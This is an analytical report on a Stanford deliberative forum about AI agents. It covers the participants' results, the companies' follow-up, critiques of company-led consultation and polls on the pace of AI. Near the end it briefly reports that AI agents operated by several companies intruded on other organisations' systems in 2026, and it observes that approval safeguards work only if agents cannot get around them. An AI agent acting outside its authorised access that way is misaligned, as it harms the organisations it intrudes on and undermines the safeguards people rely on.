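After deliberating, 74.1% of Indian participants in the wearables forum supported letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public, compared with 38.9% of Americans. Most participants in both countries also supported letting individuals decide for themselves (71.4% in India and 67.9% in the United States). For workplaces and schools, about 80% in each country wanted the institution to set the rules.

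Participants could support several of these proposals at once, and Indians did so more often than Americans. The percentages in favour of the five proposals about public places add up to about 286 in India and 175 in the United States, so the average Indian participant supported 2.9 of the five and the average American 1.7. In India, 74.1% supported letting governments decide and 37.0% supported having no rules, so at least 11% supported both.

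Some of the gap between the countries may come from a difference in acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements. Comparing the order of preferences within each country is therefore safer. Indian participants put government slightly ahead of individual choice, while American participants put individual choice well ahead of government.

The lab calls the Indian sample representative of the general population, but 63.0% of participants lived in urban areas, while most Indians live in rural areas. About 45% of participants were graduates and only 4.9% were 55 or older. A young, educated, urban group may be unusually keen on new technology, which could help explain why 84.8% of the Indians thought AI glasses would help them do what they need to at work, compared with 35.8% of the Americans.

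If national differences at the Industry-Wide Forum were as large, a combined result could be misleading. Suppose the two samples were the same size, and 45% of Americans and 75% of Indians supported letting agents make small payments without approval. Combined support would be 60%, even though most of the Americans did not support it.

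## What the companies did with the results, and the objections

### What the companies have said and done

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab quoted two of the six companies when it announced the results, and neither named anything it would change. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman, who oversees AI policy at Meta, said technology serves people better when it is grounded in their feedback. The announcement included no statement from DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle or PayPal.

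Pineau's reaction may be sincere, but it makes any influence from the forum hard to detect. If Cohere was already working on privacy, further privacy work afterwards would not show that the forum had an effect. To show an effect, a company would have to say beforehand what it intended to do, and afterwards what it had changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar standard in the theory of deliberative democracy, that people must be able to trace outcomes back to the deliberation.

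Meta comes closest to meeting it, for an earlier forum. Meta says the 2022 forum on the metaverse "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. The link is plausible, since that forum was about bullying and harassment. But the forum dealt especially with members-only spaces, while mute assist works in public ones, and Meta does not say which proposal led to the tool.

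Meta's March 2026 summary of the Industry-Wide Forum contains no product change or commitment, though Meta hopes the format can be a "blueprint" for further collaboration. The company promises updates on how each forum affects its decisions and warns that the effects can take time, which is reasonable a few months after the event. Still, in June 2026 Meta's overview page listed six forums and gave mute assist as its only example of a result.

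Before the 2022 forum, Meta promised to publish a response. For the 2023 forum on chatbots, Democracy Technologies found no prior agreement on any specific follow-up. When the lab announced the Industry-Wide Forum, it described gathering public feedback, but no company appears to have promised publicly to adopt a proposal or to explain why it had rejected one.

Outsiders would struggle to find the answer themselves. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that assesses corporate behaviour, reviewed 1,002 of the largest US companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It found limited disclosure across nine areas, including AI governance and data protection.

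### The lab's follow-up

Alice Siu had announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with a broader scope than the first. By early December there was no public sign that it had happened, but the lab took up to four months to publish the 2025 results, so a forum held in the autumn might not be public yet.

The lab also scheduled an invitation-only symposium for 27 July 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists trust, public knowledge of AI and obstacles to adoption among the topics. The call for papers also invited work on perceived risks, but the framing makes adoption the goal. Some people may choose not to give an agent access to their bank account because they have considered it and decided against it, not because an obstacle stopped them.

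Siu also co-wrote *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), which includes the forums in a larger plan. It proposes an operating environment for agents with three "pillars". Transparency requires a record of what an agent did, and accountability requires a record of why the agent did it and who was responsible. Trustworthiness depends on people stepping in when the risks are high. Agents would start by making recommendations and gain autonomy as they proved reliable, eventually working independently under rules that people oversee.

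The authors illustrate accountability with a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy to wheat or soy. The customer may have given unclear instructions, the agent may have passed them on wrongly, the agent's language model may have left the allergy out of its summary, or a restaurant worker may have failed to check the order. Without a log of each decision, nobody can tell who was at fault. The forum's published findings do not cover this problem.

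The paper cites only the announcements of the forum, not its findings. It describes the forum in the future tense, although the event had taken place two months earlier, probably because the authors drafted the passage before then. They would let agents work alone on high-volume, low-risk tasks but require human review of large transactions and clinical recommendations. This rule closely matches what the forum's participants concluded, but the authors did not get it from them.

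Cheng and colleagues hope the deliberations will help society move "toward an era of AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear", but an open consultation has to allow for people who hear the arguments and still resist.

The forum is most likely to influence industry practice through the Safe AI Agent Consortium, which the paper describes as an emerging alliance. Its core members, which include all six of the forum's companies and Anthropic, are writing joint guidelines. But the guidelines build on the three pillars, so it will be hard to tell what the public contributed unless the consortium identifies the provisions that came from the forum.

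### Who sets the agenda

Few critics have named the forum in print. Oleart and Palomo (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, mention it briefly as an example of scholars working closely with large technology companies, but they wrote before the event and based their comments on the announcement. The more developed criticisms are about company-commissioned deliberation in general, and some fit this case better than others.

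One objection is that whoever writes the questions limits the possible answers. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that government bodies put a "ceiling" on a deliberation before anyone selects the experts and participants. The same can happen when companies help to set the agenda. Meta's guiding questions for the forum, on how people should use agents and where users see the most value, presuppose that companies will release them. The public summaries include no proposal to delay or withhold agents.

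The best reply is that agents are coming anyway. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the companies, says deployment "is happening right now", so companies are already setting limits on agents by default. Asking the public about those limits may therefore do more good than asking about something no single company controls.

That is a better defence of the industry as a whole than of individual companies. PayPal can decide whether to launch its own shopping agent, even if it cannot decide whether the world gets them. Whether a company should launch an agent would also meet Meta's published criteria for a forum topic, which must be significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. Participants could say which uses worried them, and they were cautious about medical and financial ones, but they apparently could not say whether a company should wait.

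A month before the forum, the same lab ran a poll whose agenda came from a legislature. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how participants considered proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, a law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use such systems. A company choosing the agenda might prefer to leave out what the law should require of companies.

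The national poll also had control groups, but it was small. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, while the control groups had 273 and 67. The simple margin of error for a percentage near 50% is about 6.9 points for the national sample and 13.6 for Colorado.

A public agenda did not give these participants any power either. In 2026 Colorado narrowed the law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new version replaces the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with a provision that existing discrimination laws apply, and it exempts low-stakes or routine decisions. It is unclear whether the deliberation influenced the legislators. But unlike PayPal customers, who can only complain or leave if they dislike the company's agents, Coloradans who dislike the change can vote against the people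 who made it.

### Advice without obligation

Ovadya, who had observed Meta's 2022 process from the inside, later helped develop a scale for how much power an organisation hands over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical case, a company's rules for agents that make payments.

| Level | Role of the public process | Rules for payment agents |
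|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the company | Participants favour approval before payment, and the company decides what to do about it |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | Participants write the rule, and the company can amend or veto it only through a procedure it set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the rule if that is legal and feasible |
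| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises | The company must convene a binding process before its agents gain a new power, such as borrowing money |
| 5 | Controls the system itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

By these definitions, the Industry-Wide Forum belongs at level 1. A promise from the companies would not have been enough for level 2, because "approval before finalising an action" is not yet a rule. Participants would also have had to settle details such as which payments need approval.

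Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level is risky if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, since it can bind an organisation to a poor decision. In the Industry-Wide Forum, 503 people had two short sessions on a platform with a faulty prompting system, so it would be rash to let the results settle the rules for products that millions of people use.

However, this argument does not count against promising a reasoned reply. Governments often agree in advance only to "consider" an assembly's recommendations, and Democracy Technologies notes that several then did little or nothing. But voters can put pressure on a government that ignores the recommendations. The outlet suggested Meta could commit to a specific response before future forums. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called the question of follow-up fair and said the company's commitment was "very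 real".

Meta has accepted firmer obligations elsewhere, which shows that a company can choose to give up some control. Its Oversight Board, an outside body funded through an irrevocable trust, rules on whether the company should remove particular posts or suspend users. Meta has pledged to obey those rulings unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's broader recommendations.

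### Legitimacy without power

If a forum only advises, the company may gain more from it than the public does. Meta's *Governance Innovation* overstates what a level 1 forum does when it claims that Community Forums "place more control in the hands of users", because users give their views but Meta keeps control. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, compare the purposes, remits and outcomes of deliberations commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these three aspects, the Industry-Wide Forum has the least to show so far on outcomes.

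Besides the lack of power, Oleart and Palomo object to "deliberative technosolutionism", their term for the belief that technology can fix the problems of citizens' assemblies and similar small forums. They argue that improving the software distracts from the question of who owns AI, and that it draws people into politics as separate individuals rather than through parties, unions and movements that can exert pressure.

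If agents start ordering meals through DoorDash, for example, they could change couriers' work and the terms restaurants get. A random sample of 503 people will include few couriers, and the forum's guiding questions were about value to users. A couriers' union could bargain over the change, but a sample of the public has no further role after the final survey.

On the other hand, most people belong to no organisation that speaks for them on AI agents, and a random sample can include them. Polling them also does not stop a union from acting. Unions, regulators and journalists could use the results as evidence, which is probably the best reason to publish them. Without percentages, though, this forum's summaries would be of limited help.

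Siu, one of the forum's organisers, made the case for public input two months before the event in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). She argues that small groups inside companies write rules affecting millions of people, and that competition and internal blind spots lead even well-meaning teams astray. She adds that without public involvement, people learn about the rules only when reporters expose a failure. But she also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asks policymakers to create incentives for deliberation, so she accepts a good part of the objection.

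Ovadya also had mixed views of Meta's metaverse forum in 2023. He called it a "valuable proof of concept" for democratic governance across borders and reported that 82% of participants would recommend the format for future company decisions. But he thought participants needed more power and the process needed to be more open before it could be truly democratic. His praise was reasonable for a first large trial. By the end of 2025, however, Meta had taken part in several more forums without giving participants a binding say, so the forums' value as experiments had become a weaker excuse for withholding one.

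Outside vetting of the briefing materials can stop a company from slanting the arguments, but vetters who receive a finished list of questions cannot make the company act on the answers.

Some critics would exclude the companies from the process. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly independent of AI laboratories and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but any of them may settle for a hare if they doubt the others will stay. Similarly, a laboratory might slow down if it trusted its rivals to do so too. Evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds, cannot provide that trust.

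Landemore and Tang are concerned with the pace of the most advanced AI, but a smaller version of the problem applies to safeguards for agents. In this invented example, two payment companies choose whether to make their agents ask before paying. If both do, customers come to trust such agents and each company gains 4. If only one does, it gains 0 because impatient customers leave, and its rival gains 3. If neither does, each gains 3.

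Suppose one company thinks its rival will require approval with probability p. Requiring it is then worth 4p on average, which beats 3 only if p is above 3/4. Now suppose a forum shows that many customers value approval, so that requiring it alone is worth 2 instead of 0:

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

This is greater than 3 if p is above 1/2. Public findings can therefore make a safeguard easier to adopt even if they aren't binding, which is the strongest argument for consulting across an industry rather than one company at a time. Public commitments would help more directly, because they would give each company reason to raise its estimate of p.

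An independent assembly would have more credibility with outsiders, but it might know less about the products that companies are planning. It would also have no authority over the companies unless they or governments granted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a safety body that they say is modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works because a government agency oversees it. The Safe AI Agent Consortium's guidelines could also be weak without government oversight.

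### How long the findings will hold

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that informed opinion can provide "durable steers" in a fast-changing field. This is plausible, because people who have already heard the main counter-arguments may be less likely to change their minds when they hear them again. But the lab itself tied these preferences to an early phase, and new facts can change even a considered opinion.

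*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems during 2026. In November 2025, before these intrusions, participants were more open to risky uses if an agent needed their approval. That safeguard works only if the agent cannot get around it. Someone who learned of the intrusions might want stronger protection or decide against giving an agent the task at all.

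Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 on the pace of AI.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow or stop AI research and development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow or stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% |
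| AP-NORC | September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, yet their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac mentioned powerful systems in its question and gave respondents a reason to wait, which probably explains much of the gap. The 12-point rise from the Fox poll to the Economist poll is weak evidence of a trend, because Fox asked about the use of AI and The Economist about its advance. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll in September, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

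None of these polls contradicts the forum, since a person can want slower development and still be happy for an agent to book a restaurant. The polls also covered only Americans, so they can't be compared with the Indian half of the project, and their respondents had no briefing or discussion. The companies' forum apparently included no question about the pace of development. Deliberation might reduce the majority for slowing down, because it left Americans in the wearables forum more positive about AI's effects on their own lives, but it might also increase it.

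Findings about agents would remain useful only if the companies could tell when they were out of date. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a public decision could bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Similarly, a rule that agents must ask before paying could stand until their error rate fell below an agreed level, and then a new sample of the public would decide whether to relax it. Cheng and colleagues also want agents to gain autonomy only with measured reliability and explicit human approval, but they let companies and users decide how much autonomy to allow.
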